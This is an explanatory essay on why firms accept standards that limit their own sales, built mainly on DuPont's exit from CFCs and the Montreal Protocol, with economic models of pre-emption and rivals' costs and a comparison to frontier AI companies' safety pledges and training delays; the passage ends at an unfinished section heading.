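# Why firms sometimes adopt standards that limit their own sales, and what that predicts for AI

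## What is a self-limiting standard, and why is it surprising that firms adopt one?

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The American chemical company DuPont, the world's dominant CFC maker, responded in 1975 that the science was unsettled and that restrictions would be expensive. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans. But in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the reversal to a mixture of commercial interest, public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation.

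A self-limiting standard is a rule that firms adopt, or ask for, even though it reduces their own sales, growth or freedom to act. This excludes most engineering standards, such as a common shape for plugs and sockets, which manufacturers agree on because it helps each of them sell more. It also excludes codes that only record what every member already does. The firm's motive doesn't have to be noble. DuPont expected to earn more from the chemicals that would replace CFCs, but its withdrawal from CFCs still counts because it gave up its own product before anyone had ordered a complete stop.

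Companies racing to build the most capable AI systems have also promised to hold back. It is still an open question whether they will accept such limits and keep to them once the limits hurt their business.

### Four forms of restraint

Restraint of this kind comes in four forms, which are easy to confuse because a company may use several of them at once.

The simplest self-limiting standard is one that a firm sets for itself alone. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer-products company, announced at a news conference that it would phase out CFCs as propellants in its sprays. Other large companies followed its example, but each decided for itself and had no obligation to the others. DuPont's 1988 announcement likewise bound only DuPont, which could have withdrawn it.

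When firms in an industry agree on a code, each gives something up, expecting its competitors to give up the same. A month after DuPont's announcement, for example, fifteen makers of foam food containers promised to sign agreements to switch from CFCs to safer substitutes by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

Firms sometimes restrain themselves to head off a stricter law, which is called pre-emption. The code they adopt can read exactly like an ordinary industry code, but they sign it because they expect a law if they don't, so they have less reason to keep it once the threat fades. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, is a borderline case. President Trump called it "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution"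 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations." Outsiders can't easily tell whether fear of those laws led any firm to sign. The accord also sets few limits. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead.

Some firms instead ask a government to bind them and their rivals by law. In its *Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon-Ozone-Greenhouse Issues*, DuPont (1986) supported a protocol under a United Nations convention that would limit CFC emissions worldwide. Such a request is self-limiting only if the law would bind the firm making it, and it restrains no one until governments act. DuPont kept making CFCs in the meantime.

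In practice, firms mix these forms. After the 1988 reversal, Joseph Glas, who directed DuPont's CFC division, committed the company to a complete exit by the turn of the century. He also urged all nations to speed up ratification of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted CFC production (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). DuPont could carry out the exit by itself, but the treaty needed governments to ratify it and would also bind DuPont's competitors.

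### Costs and statements

A firm that follows a self-limiting standard gives up sales, time or money that it would otherwise have kept. A firm can announce such a standard while giving up almost nothing, and it takes some care to tell whether a firm is following a standard or has only announced one.

In 1975 DuPont officials pledged to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment." The pledge cost the company nothing until that condition was met, and it didn't name anyone outside the company to decide which research was credible. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter dated March 4, which Greenpeace quotes in *Du Pont*, writing that the company "stands by its 1975 commitment." Three weeks later, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of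 Interest*, DuPont reversed itself, a decision as compatible with the pledge as the refusal had been.

At first, even DuPont's reversal was partly just a statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, DuPont gave no timetable, whereas the container makers had a deadline, and company officials expected substitutes for refrigeration to take at least five more years. The reversal became a phase-out in the strict sense, meaning a scheduled end to a product, only when Glas gave a date that outsiders could check. DuPont would bear the cost as its factories cut their output.

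Spending can also be mistaken for a self-limiting standard. In the 1970s DuPont and other chemical companies put about $3–5 million into academic research on the ozone theory. The research did not limit any company's sales of CFCs, and DuPont was at the same time urging Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science to settle.

A standard may also take business from a firm other than the one that gets credit for adopting it. When Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs, the companies that made them lost its business. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the consumer companies' decisions put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

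### Why adoption is puzzling

Suppose several firms make a harmful product, and all of them would be better off if they all cut back, perhaps because the public would stop blaming the industry. Each firm still does better by selling as much as before, whatever its rivals do. If they cut back, it shares the benefit, keeps its own sales and may pick up some of theirs, and if they don't, cutting back alone would lose it sales and prevent little of the harm. Since every firm can see this, each has reason to free-ride, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without giving up sales of its own, and an agreement to cut back should break down or never form.

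This can happen even when the firms are sincere. A manager who would comply if everyone else did has reason to stop once a competitor seems to be cheating, and each firm that quits makes restraint more expensive for the rest.

In the mid-1970s DuPont dominated the CFC business with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, so if it had stopped alone, other firms would still have made most of the world's CFCs. Instead, American customers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols, while European governments rejected the American approach and European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so the European producers probably gained share more by keeping their own customers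 than by capturing American ones.

Consumer pressure and regulation forced much of that loss on the American firms, so it isn't an example of voluntary restraint backfiring. But it does show what a firm could expect if it held back while others didn't. Consistent with that experience, DuPont argued in its 1986 statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" because of the trade questions that controls would raise.

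### The frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The American ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and SpaceXAI, which signed the White House accord as xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with them, largely through models that anyone can download.

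These companies use several recurring terms when they talk about restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines training as the multi-stage process in which a model learns from data through repeated adjustments to its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network connect. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that needs the most computing power, the model learns general patterns from huge quantities of material over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Release means making a trained model available for others to use, study or build on. A model has open weights if its developer has published them for download, after which the developer has no practical way to recall them. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with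 less and less human work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry.

A developer can hold back at any of these points. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how far it acts as people intend. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

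Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate one US developer from the next, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). On those figures, the delay would use up roughly a ninth to a quarter of the lead over China, if Chinese developers don't slow down too and starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late. The financial cost is less clear. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can have many causes. The evidence for both the delay and the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have kept comes only from Anthropic.

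Other announcements are less clearly costly to the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." Delaying a listing doesn't in itself delay the release of a model, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Like DuPont's 1975 pledge, these typically commit the company to act only if a condition is met, and apart from the testing they cost little until then.

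In theory, AI developers have a strong incentive to free-ride on each other's restraint. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a developer that slows down may lose customers to competitors. Amodei's September essay seems to take this incentive into account. He committed Anthropic, alone if need be, to embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. But he left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies, with government support. Evaluators set a company back little against its competitors, while slowing down may set it back a good deal. Yet two months later Anthropic delayed its own pretraining without any such coordination.

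Part of Amodei's explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that good practice spreads. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top." If it works as he describes, a firm that restrains itself makes up some of its losses by attracting talent, and its rivals partly match its restraint. But his evidence is his own hiring experience, and he accepts that competition also pushes companies to cut safety precautions to get ahead.

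DuPont, the container makers and Anthropic all accepted, or at least announced, a limit that the free-riding argument would have had them avoid. Six conditions may help to explain why firms do this and whether the restraint lasts:

- Threat of law: firms expect harsher binding rules if they do nothing.
- Shared reputation: the public blames the whole industry for one firm's failure.
- Profitable substitute: the firm has another product that earns as much or more once a rule restricts the old one.
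- Coverage: the standard binds nearly every firm that could take the sales given up.
- Verification: outsiders or rivals can check whether a firm complies.
- Sanctions: a firm that breaks the standard loses something it values.

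## When does theory say a firm should want such a standard?

The free-riding argument includes the sales a firm gives up by holding back but leaves out what the firm might get in return. Economists and political scientists have suggested that it might gain relief from a harsher law, an advantage over rivals, a better public standing for the whole industry, or a label that customers trust. These explanations lead to different predictions about which firms will want a standard and whether they will prefer a private code or a law.

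### Heading off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses pre-emption, in which firms regulate themselves to head off a law. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) explains the reasoning for general readers. If an industry deals with the most urgent part of a problem, politicians and the public may decide that their effort is better spent elsewhere. The firms then avoid a costly political fight and choose their own methods instead of following an inflexible rule. Lyon adds that the public is unlikely to lose by this, because activists who think the industry has done too little can still use the resources they saved to press for a law. His argument depends on how well activists can see what the industry has done.

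The bargain can raise every firm's profit, as an invented example shows. Each firm earns 100 if it sells freely, 90 if it follows a voluntary standard and 50 under a strict law. The chance of the law is 0.5 if no firm follows the standard and 0.1 if all of them do. If none follow it, a firm's expected profit (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. If all follow it, each firm's expected profit is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86, which is 11 higher.

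If one firm then cheats, the effect depends on how many firms there are. In an industry with many firms, legislators barely notice, and the chance of the law rises only to 0.15. If there are just two firms, one of them cheating might put the chance back at 0.5.

| Situation | Chance of the law | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 0.5 | 75 |
| Everybody holds back | 0.1 | 86 |
| One of many firms cheats: the cheat | 0.15 | 92.5 |
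| One of many firms cheats: each of the others | 0.15 | 84 |
| One of two firms cheats: the cheat | 0.5 | 75 |
| One of two firms cheats: the other | 0.5 | 70 |

With two firms, restraint holds without a penalty, because a firm that cheated would see its payoff fall from 86 to 75. With many firms, cheating brings in an extra 6.5, so the standard survives only if every cheat is sure to face a penalty of more than 6.5. If the industry catches only half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 13. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 65, which is more than the strict law would cost.

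A firm that is considering cheating has little reason to believe the others if they threaten to abandon the standard as soon as anyone cheats. After a single defection, the other firms still earn 84 each by keeping to the standard, while abandoning it would return every firm to 75.

The same figures give two thresholds. A firm stays in voluntarily only if its leaving would push the chance of a law above 0.28, because beyond that point a cheat's expected profit drops below 86. This favours standards among a few large firms, each of which knows that its own conduct could bring on a law. The second threshold is a 0.2 chance of a law without any restraint. Below it, a firm that sells freely expects more than 90, the most the standard could give it. Even a perfectly enforced code would then earn firms less than selling freely, and those that signed only to pre-empt a law should let it lapse.

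### Rules that cost rivals more

Some firms gain from a costly rule because it costs their competitors more, whereas pre-emption assumes that a strict law would hurt every firm. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) treats this strategy as an antitrust problem and compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one. The predator loses money faster than its victim, in the hope of later profits. A dominant firm that raises a rival's costs profits sooner, because the rival quickly cuts its output. The dominant firm can then raise its price or take a larger share of the market, even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

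Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on the fringe's marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more unit:

price rise = rise in fringe's marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

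Here m is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price goes up, and s measures how strongly the fringe expands its output. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, d is 0.5 and s is 1. A rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $5. If customers respond more strongly to price, with d at 2, the price rises by only $2. So a firm should favor costly rules more when its customers lack good substitutes for the product.

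Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits even when it raises every firm's costs equally. This can happen if newcomers can't easily enter, customers keep buying at higher prices, and the cost of an extra unit rises by more than average cost. A costly rule is therefore weak evidence that firms are sacrificing profit, since customers may end up paying for it.

A profitable substitute gives a firm a similar advantage. Using the earlier numbers, suppose one firm has developed a replacement for the harmful product. Without a law, customers stick with the old product and every firm earns 100. If a law bans the old product, customers have to switch, and this firm earns 110 while its rivals fall to 50. Raising the chance of the law from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut a rival's expected profit from 75 to 55 but raise this firm's from 105 to 109. Maxwell and Briscoe explain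 DuPont's reversal on CFCs partly in this way.

A voluntary code would help a firm with a substitute much less than a law would. Its rivals have no reason to sign a code that sends their customers to the substitute, and if they did sign, they would have a strong reason to cheat. A law covers firms that would never sign a code, and a government enforces it. If the firm withdrew the old product on its own, its rivals would take the sales. The rivals might propose a milder code to prevent the law, in which case the firm should oppose the code and keep asking for the law. A firm with no substitute should usually prefer the code, which is more flexible and which it can leave.

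The aluminium company Alcoa took a similar position on climate change. In 2003 the head of its energy division described Alcoa's decision to testify in favour of a mandatory climate law. He stressed that any law handing out emission permits should account for past progress, and Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5% from a 1990 benchmark. Lyon noted in Regulation that the aluminium, oil, car and electricity industries were all divided over voluntary action on the climate. He concluded that individual companies were seeking an advantage over competitors. If they had been trying to pre-empt regulation, one would expect each industry to act together.

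Cutting back first can also help a firm get the law it wants. Lyon argues that when a company voluntarily gives up a product, it shows regulators that doing so is feasible and cheaper than they had thought, and that politicians may find this more convincing than lobbying. But the company may then face a tighter rule itself. Puller (2006) calls this the "ratchet" effect, and a firm's incentive to influence the rule depends on how this effect compares with the gain from raising rivals' costs.

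### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that would profit from a law still has to persuade a legislature to pass it, and the firm's profits are a poor reason for legislators to do so. The economist Bruce Yandle proposed an explanation for how such laws pass anyway. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared that the reviewers would get rid of the rules.

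Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors are closed. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce.

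The commercial partner's influence may show in the details of a rule. Lyon recalls a 1970s campaign by environmentalists from the western United States and eastern companies that mined high-sulphur coal. They got Congress to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on all new coal-fired power units, whatever coal the units burned. The rule took away much of the advantage of western mines, whose low-sulphur coal would have been a cheaper way to cut emissions.

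Yandle thought that such arrangements were stable but could break. Rules that once protected firms can hamper them when new technology arrives or when the price of labour, materials or capital changes unexpectedly. Voters may also learn that a rule does them more harm than good. A firm's support for a law should therefore last about as long as the law favours its products.

The theory fits too easily, because almost any law has somebody who profits from it and somebody who thinks it right. Finding both after a law has passed is therefore weak evidence for the theory. There is stronger evidence if a company changes sides when its commercial interests change but the moral case stays the same.

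### A shared reputation and a private label

None of this explains why competitors would restrict themselves when their products are similar and no law would give one an advantage over another. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), start from the fact that one firm's failure can hurt the others. They compare an industry's reputation to a fishery, which many people use and any of them can damage.

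Outsiders have several reasons to blame every firm in an industry. They often can't see which firms are careful. Applying one policy to the whole industry can also be easier. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Activists may pick a target almost at random, often a famous brand that behaves no worse than its competitors. Investors seem to expect one firm's problems to hurt its competitors. Barnett and King cite Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that one drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 competitors' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

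This gives careful firms a reason to care what careless ones do, especially after a disaster has changed how the public sees the industry. But their code may not limit anything. The firms might improve their conduct, but Barnett and King point out that they might also pool their lobbying and advertising, or get better at reassuring people after an accident. Any of these could protect the industry's reputation, and advertising is often cheaper than selling less. Firms outside the code can also free-ride on the reputation it earns.

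*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) treats voluntary environmental programs as clubs in the economist's sense. A club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up and that non-members don't get. Here the benefit is a credible label. Customers, regulators and suppliers would like to reward cleaner firms but can't identify them, and a firm's own claims are hard to trust. If a program is respected, they can use its membership to see which firms have accepted its obligations.

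Prakash and Potoski's main case is ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. By 2010 it covered 250,000 facilities in 155 countries. They found that, on average, joining reduced the time US facilities spent in breach of government rules and the toxic pollutants those facilities released. Firms with middling records were keener to join than the cleanest or the dirtiest.

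*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) divides the rules that determine a label's value into two sets. The first is the club's standards, which set out what members have to do. Stricter standards should make outsiders value the label more, but fewer firms will find it worth the cost. More members make a label better known, but a label that every firm carries distinguishes none of them. The second set, called "swords", consists of outside audits, publication of the results, and sanctions against members that don't comply. Without these, firms with bad practices to hide may have the most to gain from joining.

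Even a strict, well-policed club fails if nobody rewards its members. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which information about a program to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy the clothes it covered, but had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Regulators may reward members more dependably than shoppers do. After the US Environmental Protection Agency launched a voluntary program called 33/50, it inspected participants 6.6% less often and other firms 8% more often, although it had promised no special treatment.

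### Six conditions and the evidence against them

Showing that a standard might solve a problem doesn't establish that firms adopted it for that purpose. Barnett and King call this mistaken inference "bad functionalism", a phrase they borrow from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Each of the six conditions therefore needs some evidence that could count against it.

A firm may want a standard because it faces a threat of law, shares a reputation with other firms, or has a profitable substitute to sell. The first reason is pre-emption, in which firms adopt a standard to head off a law. Evidence against it would be firms accepting real costs when no law was in prospect, or keeping to a strict standard long after the threat had passed. Voluntary government programs are weak counterexamples when they offer firms help and good publicity in return for modest steps, because joining them shows little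 about why firms would accept something costly. The Clinton administration turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes after abandoning its proposed energy tax in 1993. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when a tax is politically impossible.

If shared reputation matters, one firm's accident should hurt its competitors, as Barnett and King report among US chemical firms. Once that happens, careful firms should push for a common code. This condition would look doubtful if competitors usually gained from a rival's disgrace, or if firms wrote strict codes even where the public could easily tell good performers from bad ones and a careful firm could therefore protect itself by its own conduct.

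The idea of a profitable substitute combines the theory of raising rivals' costs with Yandle's commercial partner. It predicts that firms with the best substitutes will ask for restrictions and that firms without one will resist. A firm that campaigned to ban its main product with nothing to sell in its place would count strongly against this prediction, as would a firm that held the leading substitute and still fought the ban. But a firm may develop a substitute because it already expects a law, in which case the substitute doesn't explain why the law came about.

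Whether a standard lasts depends on coverage, verification and sanctions, because a firm in the worked example gains 6.5 by cheating. A firm that never signed is in the same position as the cheat, except that the code's penalties don't apply to it. It may also pick up customers from the firms that hold back, which would make staying outside more profitable than the example shows. If a standard survived for years while large outsiders took its members' sales, that would suggest coverage matters less than argued here. Clubs such as ISO 14001 are a partial exception. They don't need every factory to join, because members who earn enough from the label can afford to lose some business to outsiders.

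Verification matters because a penalty deters only firms that expect to be caught. Lasting compliance that nobody could check at the time would be evidence against this claim, but researchers can't easily check it either. The best chance of finding such evidence is a case in which reliable measurements became available only later and showed that firms had complied all along.

Sanctions include anything of value that a firm loses by breaking the standard, such as its membership, its label or its insurance. Private codes have trouble imposing them because a member that dislikes a penalty can leave, and Barnett and King note that antitrust law often forbids industry bodies to control and punish their members. Some sociologists doubt that penalties are needed. In their view, as Potoski and Prakash describe it, firms in the same professional networks teach one another good practice and come to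 regard it as normal. The United Nations' Global Compact on corporate responsibility follows this approach. If firms kept to costly codes for years when breaking them carried no penalty, these sociologists would be right. The case would have to involve many firms, because in the two-firm example each firm keeps to the standard without any penalty, to avoid triggering the law.

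## Why did DuPont and its rivals accept the end of CFCs?

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for most of the fourteen years between the first scientific warning and its decision to stop making them. The company and the product stayed the same, so the case is useful for seeing which changes around them mattered.

### The fight over spray cans

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, investigated what would happen to them and proposed in a 1974 paper in *Nature* that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks the gases apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine catalyzes the reaction that turns ozone into oxygen. Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone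 molecules.

DuPont responded with its conditional promise to stop production, which *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates to 1974. The company repeated the promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on June 30, 1975. About two weeks later, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale."

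DuPont's customers began dropping CFCs before the research was complete. Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, stopped using them as propellants in June 1975, and other consumer-goods companies followed. In March 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other federal agencies banned CFCs from most sprays. By then CFC makers had lost much of that market. According to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), CFC releases from sprays fell about 40%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

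Spray makers could move quickly because they could switch to pumps and cheaper propellants. Hydrocarbon propellants save American consumers an estimated $165 million a year, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). DuPont had a less damaging gas in mind for sprays, but customers and regulators moved too fast for the company to bring it to market, so it had no substitute to sell to spray makers.

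After losing about a fifth of the world market, the American producers had more CFC plants than they needed. DuPont could no longer raise its prices, and Maxwell and Briscoe show that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law. He had DuPont help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The EPA soon used that act to propose its part of the spray ban, according to the CPSC, the federal consumer safety agency, at the time. Maxwell and Briscoe nonetheless argue that Shapiro's approach prepared DuPont to change course a decade later, because its staff knew how to work with regulators.

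### DuPont gives up on substitutes

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits beyond sprays and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont and other makers and users of CFCs formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to stop the proposal. The pressure for regulation soon faded anyway. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4%. The new Reagan administration also had little sympathy for more regulation.

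DuPont spent some $70 million on CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It then stopped funding the research. Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) reports that manufacturers generally abandoned such work around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a law that would make anyone buy them. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

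### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline, and scientists argued over whether CFCs or natural processes were responsible. The public was alarmed long before researchers settled the question.

DuPont looked at the science again because CFC production figures showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of spray cans. The figures came from a reporting system that DuPont had helped the chemical industry's trade association set up. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating what continued growth would do. Using models similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, they found significant ozone loss in almost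 every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise further, and senior management agreed. Meanwhile, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

DuPont and other producers understood that even a freeze on CFCs would probably lead to a phase-out, because a customer planning to sell more air conditioners each year would not stay with a coolant whose supply could not grow.

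DuPont let the Alliance announce its change of position first, then announced its own in September 1986. DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but it accepted that emissions three to five times higher would do serious damage. It estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if governments supplied the incentive. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

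The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). They agreed to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. DuPont supported this phase-down. It wanted 20 to 30 years for a complete transition, whereas the EPA wanted ten.

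On March 15, 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Eleven days earlier, Heckert had told three senators that DuPont would go on making CFCs. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production because the ozone layer could recover only if CFC output nearly ended. Senior management accepted within a week.

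A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect "one time that week." That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had considered the commercial side in 1986 and was already moving to substitutes. Mike Harris of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British rival, did not see the announcement as a major change, since it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would disappear.

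### Why the new market needed a law

DuPont owned more than half of America's CFC capacity, which made it a low-cost producer. But CFCs had become a commodity that buyers chose mainly on price, and the company had to offer large customers heavy discounts. By 1987 CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue, at below-average profit margins.

CFC producers stood to earn better margins on the substitutes. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. They were harder to make, and each would need a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete. In 1989 DuPont predicted that two families of substitute, HCFCs and HFCs, would replace about 39% of CFC use by 2000. At those prices, that smaller volume would bring in roughly two to four times as much revenue as the CFCs had, though higher production costs would absorb part of the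 gain.

No customer had a reason to pay such a price voluntarily. As an invented example, suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs and the substitute costs seven times as much. Switching adds $12 to the cost, or 2.4% of the price. A manufacturer that switches alone must either absorb the $12 or charge more for a refrigerator that works no better. If every manufacturer has to switch, they can all raise their prices by $12 without losing customers to one another. CFCs were also a small part of the cost of real refrigerators and air conditioners, so DuPont expected its customers to accept the change.

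If DuPont had stopped selling CFCs on its own, its customers would have bought them from its rivals. A law that applied only in the United States would have helped more, but foreign manufacturers could still have used cheap CFCs, and DuPont's foreign rivals could have kept selling them. The more expensive substitutes would be worth buying everywhere only if a rule bound nearly all producers and users. DuPont's support for the treaty therefore depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would give European producers no advantage.

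### Science, fear, profit and patents

DuPont attributed its decisions to science. That fits March 1988, when the company reversed itself within days of the panel's report. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the link between chlorine and the ozone hole proven by then. Falkner thinks the evidence was still inconclusive and that DuPont could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most industries that used CFCs did. Science is a weaker explanation for 1986. Steed and McFarland used methods much like those already published, so European producers could have reached the same conclusion, but they did not join DuPont in asking for limits.

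Fear that the United States would act alone helps explain this difference. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry took decisive action. Officials at the U.S. Department of Commerce also expected such rules. In *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), written six months before the treaty, they asked whether it could take effect "within the timeframe we expect for EPA regulation." DuPont had seen in the 1970s what a purely American ban could cost, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that it preferred a diluted treaty to a stricter domestic law. That preference does not obviously explain why DuPont went beyond the treaty in 1988. Part of the reason is that its managers expected the panel's findings to bring the legal deadlines forward, so they were giving up fewer years of sales than the treaty's text suggests.

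The prospect of profit from substitutes helps explain why DuPont chose to leave the CFC business instead of defending it for as long as possible. According to Greenpeace, Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, said that with 70% of a $3 billion world market about to disappear by law, "there is a tremendous market potential." But DuPont had known of several possible substitutes since the late 1970s and still fought the EPA's 1980 proposal, so profit alone can't explain the change. That proposal covered only the United States, and after 1981 no rule seemed likely at all.

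The Europeans were probably wrong to suspect a secret breakthrough. Dugoua counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She estimates that the Protocol raised patenting on the substitutes by about 400%, or by 135% using a different statistical method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. But patenting rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Patent counts can't show how confident DuPont's managers were in private, but they suggest that in 1986 the company was betting on its ability to develop substitutes it didn't yet have. The treaty then gave DuPont and its rivals a reason to develop them.

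Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), suggested another commercial motive in 1990. He said the industry supported the Protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could now sell more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence. Their denial is weak evidence, since they had a motive to make it, but the dates support them. CFCs had been on the market since about 1930, and by 1978 four other American companies were making them in bulk. Expired patents may help explain why CFCs earned so little, but they don't explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986.

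The best explanation combines fear of American law with the prospect of profit. Once DuPont expected to lose CFC sales at home whatever it did, a worldwide limit offered it a new market to make up for them. The scientific findings of 1988 then sped up an exit it was already preparing for.

### What the customers did

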